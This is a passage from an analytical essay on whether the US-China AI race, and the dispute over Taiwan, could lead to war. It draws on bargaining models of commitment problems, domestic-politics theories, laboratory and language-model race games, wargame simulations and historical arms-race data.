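Under both assumptions, a rise to 0.7 leads to war and a rise to 0.3 does not. A rise to 0.5 leads to war only if A makes the offers.

States that look further ahead than two periods have more to lose from decline. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) lets bargaining continue indefinitely and assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the jump has to exceed about 11 percentage points, and if it destroys a fifth, 25 points. If war destroys half the prize or more,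 no jump is big enough.

### What AI would have to do

In the two-period example with B making the second offer, AI would have to raise one country's chance of winning from 0.2 to more than 0.6 before the two could renegotiate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. That premise would put the United States' chance of winning close to 1. China would then be the declining state, although discussions of shifting power usually treat it as the rising one.

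Fearon doubts that AI could have such an effect. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear attack, since a weaker state could still smuggle bombs into cities if its missiles failed. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are, so d in Powell's formula remains very high. But Fearon is writing about taking territory from a nuclear-armed state, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. AI might change the odds of a successful blockade or landing there without changing the nuclear balance.

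A slow shift does not meet the condition. If A's chance of winning rose from 20% to 70% in ten steps of 5 percentage points, each step would be smaller than the 11 points that Powell's formula requires when war destroys a tenth of the prize. The two states could adjust the terms a little at each step.

A shift that the declining state considers merely possible does not lead to war either. Suppose B thinks AI will either raise A's chance to 0.7 or leave it at 0.2. B's average estimate exceeds 0.6 only if it is more than 80% sure that the technology will work. If A makes every offer, 40% is enough, but that is still a lot of confidence about a rival's secret research. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, similarly argues that intelligence about the other side's AI would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious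 threshold at which to attack. It adds that neither country would be likely to manage to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Other writers find war more plausible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. If governments believed this, they would expect to lose less by fighting, so a smaller shift in power could justify it, but they might be wrong that the war would stay limited.

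Shifts too small to cause a war matter more for the AI race. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and A offers no compensation in advance. B's best share in the second period falls from 0.9 to 0.8. B would therefore gain from building its own AI if that prevented the rise and cost less than 0.1. A can reason the same way, and both may pay for a race that leaves the odds unchanged.

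If two states disagreed about nothing, better odds in a war would give one state nothing to demand and the other little reason to spend in response. The more they value what they dispute, the more each will spend for a given improvement in its odds. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect Taiwan to intensify the AI race, and it holds even if nobody expects AI to decide a war.

### Territory that changes future power

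In the examples so far, power shifts for reasons outside the bargaining. But territory can itself change the balance of power, because it may provide resources or a better position from which to attack. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. One of the main reasons Finland refused was that it expected Stalin to use the advantage the islands gave him to demand more.

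*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that a state can have reason to make such a concession if the land can be divided finely and each piece changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The other state then demands a slice small enough that the first would rather give it up than fight, and later demands another. This can continue until the weaker state has almost disappeared if extra land makes a big difference to the odds, but the states settle into a stable balance if it makes little difference.

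War becomes possible if a small concession makes the odds of victory jump, as giving up a river bank or a mountain pass might. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the harm from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial over an infinite future. If war permanently destroys part of the prize, the jump again has to be at least d/(1 − d), and Powell considers a jump that large less plausible.

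Taiwan fits this theory only in part. Whoever controlled its chip factories might gain a great deal of computing power at once, but factories are more fragile than high ground. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume explains that most advanced AI chips depend on American designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. If China captured the factories, it could lose access to the designs and machines, and would then have deprived the United States of chips without gaining many itself. That could still shift the balance sharply until factories elsewhere made up the loss.

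Governments can also divide chips by quota or export licence without settling who rules Taiwan. In Fearon's model, two states bargain over land that one of them already holds, but Taiwan governs itself. The United States could withdraw its support but could not hand the island over, and Taiwan's government would also influence what happened next.

Sovereignty is harder to divide than chips. Fearon finds that two patient states bargaining over something that comes only in large pieces either fight immediately or leave the status quo in place for as long as neither would rather fight than live with the present division forever. Applied to Taiwan, this suggests that AI could be dangerous if it made Beijing confident enough to prefer war to the present arrangement, even if it gave no one world domination.

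Powell objects that states could still make a deal over an indivisible prize by drawing lots for it. If A would win a war with 60% probability and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value, fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. But the loser would probably refuse to honour the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Fearon attributes indivisibility mainly to domestic politics. Princes bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, but modern leaders find this much harder, partly because of the reaction at home.

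### Issue linkage

Adding another issue to a deal can sometimes make it acceptable to both governments. Suppose a limit on AI would benefit the United States by 3 but hurt China by 1, because it would keep China in second place. Suppose also that looser export controls on chips would benefit China by 2 but hurt the United States by 1. Each proposal would fail on its own because one government would refuse it, but the two combined would leave the United States better off by 2 and China better off by 1.

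Linkage can also prevent a deal. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 1 to each side, but Beijing will sign only if Washington cancels an arms sale to Taiwan that Washington values at 3. Washington refuses, and both lose an agreement they wanted. Beijing may accept that loss to show how strongly it objects to the sale. Suspending talks is more convincing than a protest note because Beijing gives up something it values, and it is far less risky than sending warships. If this reasoning is right, governments will suspend AI talks less often as they come to value them more.

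The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering a side payment can reveal that a government does not expect to get its way otherwise, which encourages the other side to hold out. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that states are more likely to keep an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, as in the repeated game described earlier. But he argues that this also gives them more reason to bargain hard over the terms, because they will have to live with them for longer.

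States can also bargain over the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own growth if this removes the incentive to attack it. A cap on computing power would do this by holding p₂ down, instead of relying on a promise of good behaviour after p₂ had risen. Both sides would have to verify the cap, and they could know where the chips are without knowing how their owners use them. The chapter on AI standards in the Perry World House volume proposes making access to new chips conditional on inspections, with remote deactivation as a possible penalty. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments, which would remove the commitment problem.

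### Audience costs

All these models treat a state as one person with one set of aims. In practice, a leader may reject a deal that would benefit the country because it would leave the leader worse off.

Fearon developed one version of this idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public commitment. Suppose a president values conceding a dispute at −2 and fighting at −3. The president will concede, and the rival knows it. If the president first promises voters to stand firm, and breaking that promise would subtract another 2, conceding falls to −4. The president now prefers fighting to conceding, so the threat to fight is believable and the rival may give way.

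In Fearon's model, both leaders can escalate, and as they do, their audience costs (the domestic penalties for backing down) rise. The leader who faces the larger penalty is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions better than autocracies. But if both leaders escalate too far, both would rather fight than concede, and they end up in a war that either could have avoided by backing down earlier.

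This describes an ultimatum over Taiwan better than a race in AI. It is fairly easy to tell whether a president has kept a promise to defend the island, but a promise to lead in AI is much vaguer, since the president can choose whichever measure still shows a lead. More specific pledges, such as a promise never to sell China a particular chip, should be harder to abandon.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make commitments clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. This is hard to settle by studying past crises, because leaders who expect serious political damage from breaking a commitment tend not to make it. Researchers have therefore tested the theory with survey experiments.

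### Outbidding and the appearance of competence

Michael Colaresi's *Scare Tactics* (2005), a book on international rivalries, analyses outbidding, in which politicians compete to look tougher on a foreign rival. After years of hostility, citizens distrust the other country and know little about its current plans. Warnings of danger are hard to refute, and a politician who offers cooperation looks naive if the rival does not respond. Each candidate can therefore gain by being slightly tougher than the other, even if both would rather campaign on something else.

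Outbidding should weaken when voters notice how it hurts them. In AI this could take a long time, because private companies pay for much of the race and the damage from neglecting safety may appear only later. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that appealing to competition with China is essentially the only effective way to win support from both American parties for spending government resources on AI. Werner is mainly describing AI companies, but politicians who want the same spending can use the same argument.

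Leaders may also compete with a foreign rival to prove they are good at their job. Voters cannot directly observe how well a president would handle a conflict, or whether a conflict was necessary. In *War Politics* (1995), the economists Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides showed that this uncertainty can lead to avoidable wars even when voters are rational. A popular president has no need to risk a conflict, but one with a poor economic record may expect to lose the next election unless a conflict provides a chance to show other abilities.

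The same reasoning could apply to AI, where voters can see a new data centre or a record test score but not whether the country needed to hurry. Suppose a needless race would leave the country much worse off but raise a president's chance of re-election from 45% to 55%. The president would gain by racing, because nearly all the harm would fall on the public. The incentive disappears if voters can tell that the threat is invented, or if they blame the president for racing.

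### Two-level games

A leader who wants an agreement still has to get it accepted at home. Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* described this as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates with other governments and with its own legislature, interest groups and public at the same time. Putnam called the set of agreements that would be accepted at home the "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

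AI limits could be rated on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt). If Washington can get any limit from 2 to 6 accepted at home, and Beijing any limit from 5 to 9, they can agree on a limit from 5 to 6. If outbidding lowers the American maximum to 4, they cannot reach a deal, even if both leaders personally want 5.

Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator. A president who can honestly say that the Senate will accept nothing above 5 is more likely to get 5. Both governments therefore have some reason to tolerate or encourage their hardliners, but if both do, there may no longer be any agreement that both could get approved at home.

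Putnam also saw that linking issues could enlarge a win-set by changing who supports a deal at home. For example, American chipmakers might oppose a deal that only limited AI but support one that also reopened the Chinese market to them.

### Leaders without competitive elections

Even without elections to win, Xi Jinping has to keep the support, or at least the obedience, of other powerful people. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that elites in many autocracies can punish a leader who backs down, so such leaders face audience costs too. Elites are less able to do this where one person controls appointments and the security services. By that reasoning, the concentration of power under Xi has probably made it less politically risky for him to compromise on AI.

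Powell models domestic power without voters. The faction in power decides whether to go to war, and has to give a second faction enough of the country's resources to prevent a coup. Suppose the ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power under a peaceful settlement, and the country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what the two states are fighting over. If the second faction's share is 20%, Powell's formula implies that the ruling faction prefers war to any settlement the foreign state would accept if victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of staying in power above about 65%. If the second faction's share is 40%, victory would have to raise that chance above 96%.

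Leaders have less to fear from losing office in a country that treats defeated politicians well. In a democracy they can run again, so the domestic incentive to race could be stronger under one-party rule. A ruling faction might favor a race that helped it stay in power for the same reason it might favor a war, but nobody has shown that leading in AI would do much to keep a Chinese leader in office.

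Public opinion matters in China as well. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argued that Beijing uses nationalist protests to signal its intentions. Allowing them shows resolve, because they are hard to stop and could turn against the government, while suppressing them shows a willingness to compromise. Censorship lets Beijing influence whether a concession looks like a defeat, which makes retreat easier but its promises never to retreat less convincing.

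The Communist Party also relies on performance legitimacy, a claim to rule based on results such as growth, order and technological progress. It therefore has a reason to want visible success in AI, but also to avoid mass unemployment or a serious accident. Cheap and useful AI in factories and hospitals might serve the party just as well as overtaking the United States.

### The hawk's advantage

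Domestic politics may sometimes make compromise easier for the leaders who seem least likely to pursue it. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi explained why in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), whose title refers to the anti-communist president's 1972 visit to Beijing. Voters often cannot tell whether a leader proposes a policy because circumstances require it or because the leader always wanted it. They have more reason to think that circumstances require peace when a hawk proposes it than when a dove does.

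For example, suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that an AI agreement would be good for the country. They expect a hawk to sign 90% of good agreements and 10% of bad ones, and a dove to sign all good agreements and 80% of bad ones. Voters should then raise their estimate to 79% if the hawk signs, but only to 35% if the dove does.

This is a serious objection to the idea that leaders always gain by racing. Opponents also cannot easily accuse a president known as a hawk of weakness. But this advantage helps only if the hawk wants an agreement, and it shrinks if voters suspect a motive other than the national interest, such as a business deal. A politician who is tough only for show might also benefit, by campaigning against China and then signing an agreement.

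### How the two mechanisms combine

Domestic politics can turn a manageable shift in power into a dangerous one. In the two-period example, B waited when A's chance of winning rose from 0.2 to 0.5, because A could offer it the whole prize in the first period. Suppose nationalists in A will not let their leader give up more than 80% of it. B can then get at most 1.4 by waiting, compared with 1.5 by fighting, so it fights. If A's leader has to hold back a share k of the first-period prize, the condition for war becomes

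p₂ − 2p₁ > a + b − k.

Domestic resistance therefore works like a reduction in the losses that war causes. It also makes it harder for A to prevent a race by compensating B in advance.

The dispute over Taiwan also affects domestic politics. It gives politicians something concrete to be tough about, and lets them attack a limit on AI as a betrayal of the island. Their speeches may alarm Beijing. Werner warns that if China's leaders come to believe losing the AI race means permanent subjugation, they might try to take Taiwan first. In the model's terms, speeches meant for American voters would have raised Beijing's estimate of p₂.

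Some observations could still distinguish the two explanations. If a commitment problem drives the race, states should race hardest just before they expect a rival to make a sudden leap. A race that continued at the same pace whatever they expected would be evidence against that explanation. So would a refusal to accept a cap on computing power that both governments could reliably verify, because such a cap would remove most of the reason to fear p₂.

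The domestic explanation assumes that leaders race to win support at home. A leader gains no support from a project that nobody knows about, so the explanation would be weaker if governments put as much into secret AI programmes as into the ones they announce. It would also be weaker if American presidents raced just as hard in their final term, although a president may still want to help a successor from the same party. And if a dovish leader could sign a serious limit on AI without losing more support than a hawk would, neither outbidding nor the hawk's advantage could be having much effect.

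## Experiments and simulated crises

Researchers have run experiments on parts of all three explanations, although few of them concern AI.

### Two players racing for a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the closest laboratory equivalent of the AI race, an online game between pairs of strangers. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points whatever the rival chose, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

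After the fifth round and every later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners risked losing everything. Their risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

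The 340 participants who completed the experiment chose Unsafe on average 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels, and found no clear difference between them. They added the 10% group later, and its makeup was different, with 69% of its members South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they adjust for such differences, the effect of the lower risk is no longer statistically significant.

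The rules may explain why the danger mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. It earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe and splitting the prize.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of the paper's main models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and even this result is statistically significant only if the model includes each player's first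 choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned comparisons had found nothing. Their planned statistical model also gives a weaker estimate for the effect of the rival's last move (p = 0.057), so copying is plausible but not firmly established.

The experiment always has two players, so it cannot show what a third would do. But if people copy a rival's recklessness, each extra competitor is one more player who might be reckless first. The game also leaves out shared catastrophe, which the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan include. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk.

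### Larger groups

*Humans Are More Diverse* extends this game to as many as five players, all of them language models. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe when each played against copies of itself.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

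Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size. The jump from two to three players looks large for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two-player figures come from a separate set of races that the researchers did not match to the others. They also ran only ten of the larger races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

Adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 1 point a round in the two-player game but loses 0.2 points in the five-player game, because five players split the same benefit while each still gives up the same number of points for choosing Safe. If all players tie, each gets 50 points in the two-player game and 20 in the five-player game. These smaller shares may be realistic, since states would also have to divide the gains from AI, but they mean the results do not isolate the effect of the number of players.

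Language models are also poor substitutes for people in this research. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, the average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83% across seven models, compared with 56% for human players. Changing the prompt to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised a model's rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any change in group size. A model may also fail to follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

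Older experiments with people have produced mixed results. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied markets of two to five firms. Players acting as firms could all profit by producing less and keeping the price high, but each gained by producing more than its share. Pairs sometimes held back. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own profit, and groups of four or five never kept production low for long.

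Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams found nearly the opposite in 1994. Their subjects divided tokens between a private account and a group account that paid every member. When each token in the group account returned 0.3 to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten.

The two results are compatible because the benefit of cooperation changes differently with group size in the two experiments. In the group-account experiment, a token was worth 1.2 in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100, so cooperation became more valuable as the group grew. In a market, the total profit from restraint is fixed, so each firm's share shrinks as firms are added. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that breaks a perfect cartel increases its profit for that round by 12.5% when there are two firms and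 by 80% when there are five. The group account corresponds to a fixed b in the earlier repeated game, and the market to a shrinking b. A shrinking b fits AI better, so the 2004 experiment is the better guide.

Unlike governments, however, its players could not talk to each other. Miguel Fonseca and Normann found in 2012 that letting firms communicate raised their profits whatever the number of firms, and that medium-sized groups gained the most. Talks may therefore help a group of four or five AI powers more than a pair, if all of them take part.

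### Shifting power and mistrust

Researchers have also tested the commitment problem. In Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), subjects repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They reached wasteful outcomes more often when the game was more likely to continue. This is the opposite of the usual finding that a longer future helps cooperation, but it fits the theory of declining states.

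Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) tested separately the two causes of war that Fearon had identified. The commitment problem, in which states cannot make binding promises, sharply increased conflict. Hiding information about strength made no significant difference when power was already shifting. If the same holds for the AI race, a way to make promises binding would help more than publishing more test results.

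These experiments support the logic of the territorial explanation, but they did not involve territory. Their subjects bargained over money, which they could divide in any proportion and had no national feelings about.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek studied the real rivalry more directly, with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Both publics were susceptible to the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which people fail to see how their own side's defensive steps look to the other. Asking people to take the other side's perspective, a common remedy, sometimes backfired when they felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat. Taiwan is probably one of the subjects where this is most likely, since Chinese respondents who thought harder about American intentions might find them more alarming.

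### What leaders lose by backing down

Michael Tomz ran the best-known test of audience costs in 2007 with about 1,100 American adults. They all read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, although the invasion succeeded in both.

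Kertzer and Brutger argued in 2016 that this comparison mixes the penalty for breaking a promise with the penalty for making the threat in the first place. They found that the usual experimental design overstates how much people care about consistency. A president might therefore lose some support just by threatening China, which would discourage confrontation.

Chinese leaders also have some reason to care about public reactions. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) cites research showing that the Chinese government responds to public sentiment, including on foreign policy. It also cites a statement by Xi Jinping that public support is a matter of survival for the party.

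Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested such reactions in two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, published in 2019. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, so audience costs can exist without elections. But they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. They also supported restraint more when the government presented it as preparation for future success.

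If the result carries over to AI, Beijing could gain approval by promising technological greatness without speeding up AI development, and could present a limit on AI as a patient step towards strength. This would weaken the domestic explanation for the race, because even if leaders gain from looking competitive, making speeches may be the easiest way to do it.

Experiments also suggest that some leaders can compromise without political harm. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks gave Americans scenarios in which a president with either a hawkish or a dovish reputation dealt with a foreign rival. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it than when a dove did, and they tended to see such a hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage even when the attempt failed.

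This supports the theory of the hawk's advantage, although it does not show how voters would react to giving up part of a technological lead. Voters can see troops leaving a disputed area, but they would struggle to tell whether a rival was secretly training a larger model, so an AI agreement might make even a hawk look naive.

### Describing AI as a race

Few experiments vary whether people see AI described as a contest between nations. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the research group GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), describes a 2018 experiment with 2,000 American adults. Some respondents read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, others read that an arms race could lead to war, and others read an appeal to common humanity. They all then rated two policies, one to invest more in military AI and the other to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

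The messages changed respondents' views little, except that the warning about war reduced support for military investment. On average, respondents weakly supported both policies, and many did not see a conflict between them. The nationalist message did not clearly make people more eager to race, which is some evidence against the idea that politicians can easily create support this way. However, everyone, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares ways of talking about a race and cannot show the effect of mentioning one.

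A single message may also have added little after years of news coverage. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* analyses transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and finds that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often emphasised threats to the United States, while CNN more often emphasised threats to other countries and international institutions.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment that does not mention rivalry between countries. It is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, including China, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. A leader who accepted international limits might therefore gain support. But respondents might choose differently if they believed that another country would carry on developing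 AI. An experiment could test this by offering everyone the same limit on AI and telling only some of them that China, or the United States, was about to take the lead.

### Intelligence Rising

Simulation exercises can put companies, governments, elections and Taiwan into one scenario, but with less experimental control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they designed and ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and decide how to use their research effort, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

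Most sessions had eight to twelve players, although those at conferences had up to 60. In at least 25 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. No in-person session took place in China.

Races developed in most games, first between companies and later between national blocs. Companies told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy a transformative AI system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team chose to wait. Players often cheated on the few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly.

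The number of states had little to do with this, since the game has only two governments. The organisers tried extra teams in early versions, but teams with neither advanced AI research nor authority over a company that had it rarely changed the outcome. This agrees with the theoretical point that a state far from the frontier matters little to the race, but it does not show what a third state at the frontier would do.

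Taiwan came up often in the games, and when teams used military force before the final stage, it was usually over Taiwan or in a naval blockade of China. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. American companies then fell well behind because they could buy chips only from factories elsewhere, while China sometimes gained computing power by restarting production. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Taiwan was not usually decisive, and that losing chip supplies slowed AI but did not stop it.

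In these games the AI race made conflict over Taiwan more likely, whereas the territorial explanation proposes that the dispute over Taiwan drives the race. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leading bloc from deploying its system, as theories of commitment problems predict. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome depended on an agreement guaranteeing that each government would survive, whoever won.

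In the simulations, American elections disrupted long-term plans. Some American teams spent their turns only on winning the next election, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Chinese teams were more consistent. The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and much of this behavior may reflect their beliefs about the two countries. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

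The game's design also affects these results. It begins with conditions that resemble a race, and its designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The same three people designed the game, judged the players' moves and drew the lessons, with written reports available from only 17 of the 43 sessions. The organisers ran no comparison games in which, for example, Taiwan's status was already settled. Intelligence Rising is therefore much more useful for finding sequences of events that planners might have missed than for estimating how likely those sequences are.

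### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used random assignment in a crisis game. The 214 participants had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and they were divided into 48 teams, each advising an American president. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

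The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. Some read that it was highly accurate and others that it was not, and the crew's training also varied. Neither difference had a significant effect on their advice. In the second round, the president had used the weapon, which misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams then learned that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo, and this difference affected their response.

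Beliefs about China's intentions thus mattered more than the quality of the AI, as one would expect if the underlying dispute determines how dangerous a new weapon is. But the experiment had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Early choices also tended to persist. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first round, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm the situation.

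Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. These early attempts to replace human players used models that are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

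The game does not test whether Taiwan drives the AI race, because every team faced the same dispute. The Chinese side also followed a script, whereas a real Chinese government could have misread the American response or offered a way out that was not in the script.

### From volunteers to heads of government

Kertzer examined 162 pairs of experimental results in 2022, each comparing political elites with the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. Many of the differences in attitudes came from the make-up of the two groups, such as the larger share of educated men among elites, rather than from expertise. These findings address a common objection to all this work, that presidents and party leaders do not think like ordinary people.

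In a study published in 2020, Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a military crisis and varied the information they gave about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected the public to punish them heavily if they defied it. This is the best experimental support for the idea that leaders respond to incentives at home, though it concerns war rather than a technology that takes years to build.

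A member of parliament answering a questionnaire still has far less at stake than a head of government. Real leaders have secret intelligence, hear from advisers who want different things, and can postpone a decision for months. They also know their counterpart on the other side and may have to deal with that person again. The process that brings leaders to power may favour unusually ambitious or suspicious people, and an average across hundreds of volunteers could hide how such people behave.

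Experiments also cannot measure how much domestic pressure contributed to a particular decision. A 16-point rise in disapproval comes from people thinking about one invented crisis. At an election they would also be thinking about prices, jobs and the other candidate, so a president who accepted limits on AI could lose much less support. The gap between experiments and real decisions is even wider for China. Researchers can survey Chinese citizens, within the limits of censorship, but they cannot randomly assign crisis scenarios to members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and compare their answers.

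## Statistics and cases from earlier arms races

Governments in earlier arms races had budgets, careers and lives at stake, unlike volunteers in an experiment. Statistics on these races come closer to testing the territorial explanation than the other two. They provide little evidence about the effect of the number of states, because researchers nearly always compare pairs of countries, and little about leaders' motives.

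### How researchers code the past

Most of the data come from the Correlates of War, an academic project that catalogues conflicts since 1816. It records a militarized dispute when one government openly and deliberately threatens, displays or uses force against another, and a war when the fighting kills at least 1,000 soldiers. Coders also label each dispute by what the challenger wanted to change, such as a border, the other state's policy or its regime. Vasquez and Henehan (2001) used these labels in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* and found that territorial disputes were generally more likely than others to become wars.

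The Taiwan dispute is hard to classify. The United States claims no part of the island, so a strict coder would record a territorial dispute between China and Taiwan, with the United States supporting Taiwan, even though the AI race is between the United States and China.

Researchers identify rivals in two main ways, according to an article on Greece and Turkey by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl look at behaviour, especially how often two states have militarized disputes. Other researchers can easily repeat this coding, but they cannot use it to explain why disputes occur, because frequent disputes are part of how it defines rivals. William Thompson and colleagues instead judge whether each government saw the other as an enemy. These "strategic rivalries" can help explain disputes, but coding them takes more judgement.

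Arms races are even harder to code. Budgets can show that two states armed at the same time, but not that each armed because of the other. Both may fear a third country, or a new technology may have made everyone's weapons obsolete. Many researchers therefore use the term "mutual military buildup" unless they have evidence of motive. Diehl counted a buildup when both countries' military spending had grown by at least 8% a year over three years, a total increase of about a quarter.

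By that rule, the United States and China were not racing in the mid-2020s. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, just under the threshold. However, most AI spending does not appear in military budgets.

Greece's relations with the Ottoman Empire, and later Turkey, show how much such rules can miss. One group of researchers found mutual buildups in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978, and another found none in any period. Yet between 1912 and 1914 Greece and the Ottomans competed to buy dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. The two Ottoman ships were due first, so the Greek prime minister began to consider a preventive war. The First World War broke out before Greece could act, and Britain confiscated the Ottoman ships. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. A sudden advance in AI could alarm a rival just as much without showing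 up in annual spending.

### Whether territorial disputes start races

The most direct test of whether territory matters is Toby Rider's 2009 article *Understanding Arms Race Onset*, which compared different kinds of threat and found that only territorial threats made an arms race more likely. The proposed reason is that races are expensive, both immediately and later, so states avoid them unless the stakes are very high. Rider's doctoral dissertation, *The Behavioral Consequences of Territorial Competition* (2009), starts from the same idea that a state's response to a threat depends on what it could lose. This fits the earlier theoretical argument that states spend more on improving their odds in a war when they care more about what is in dispute.

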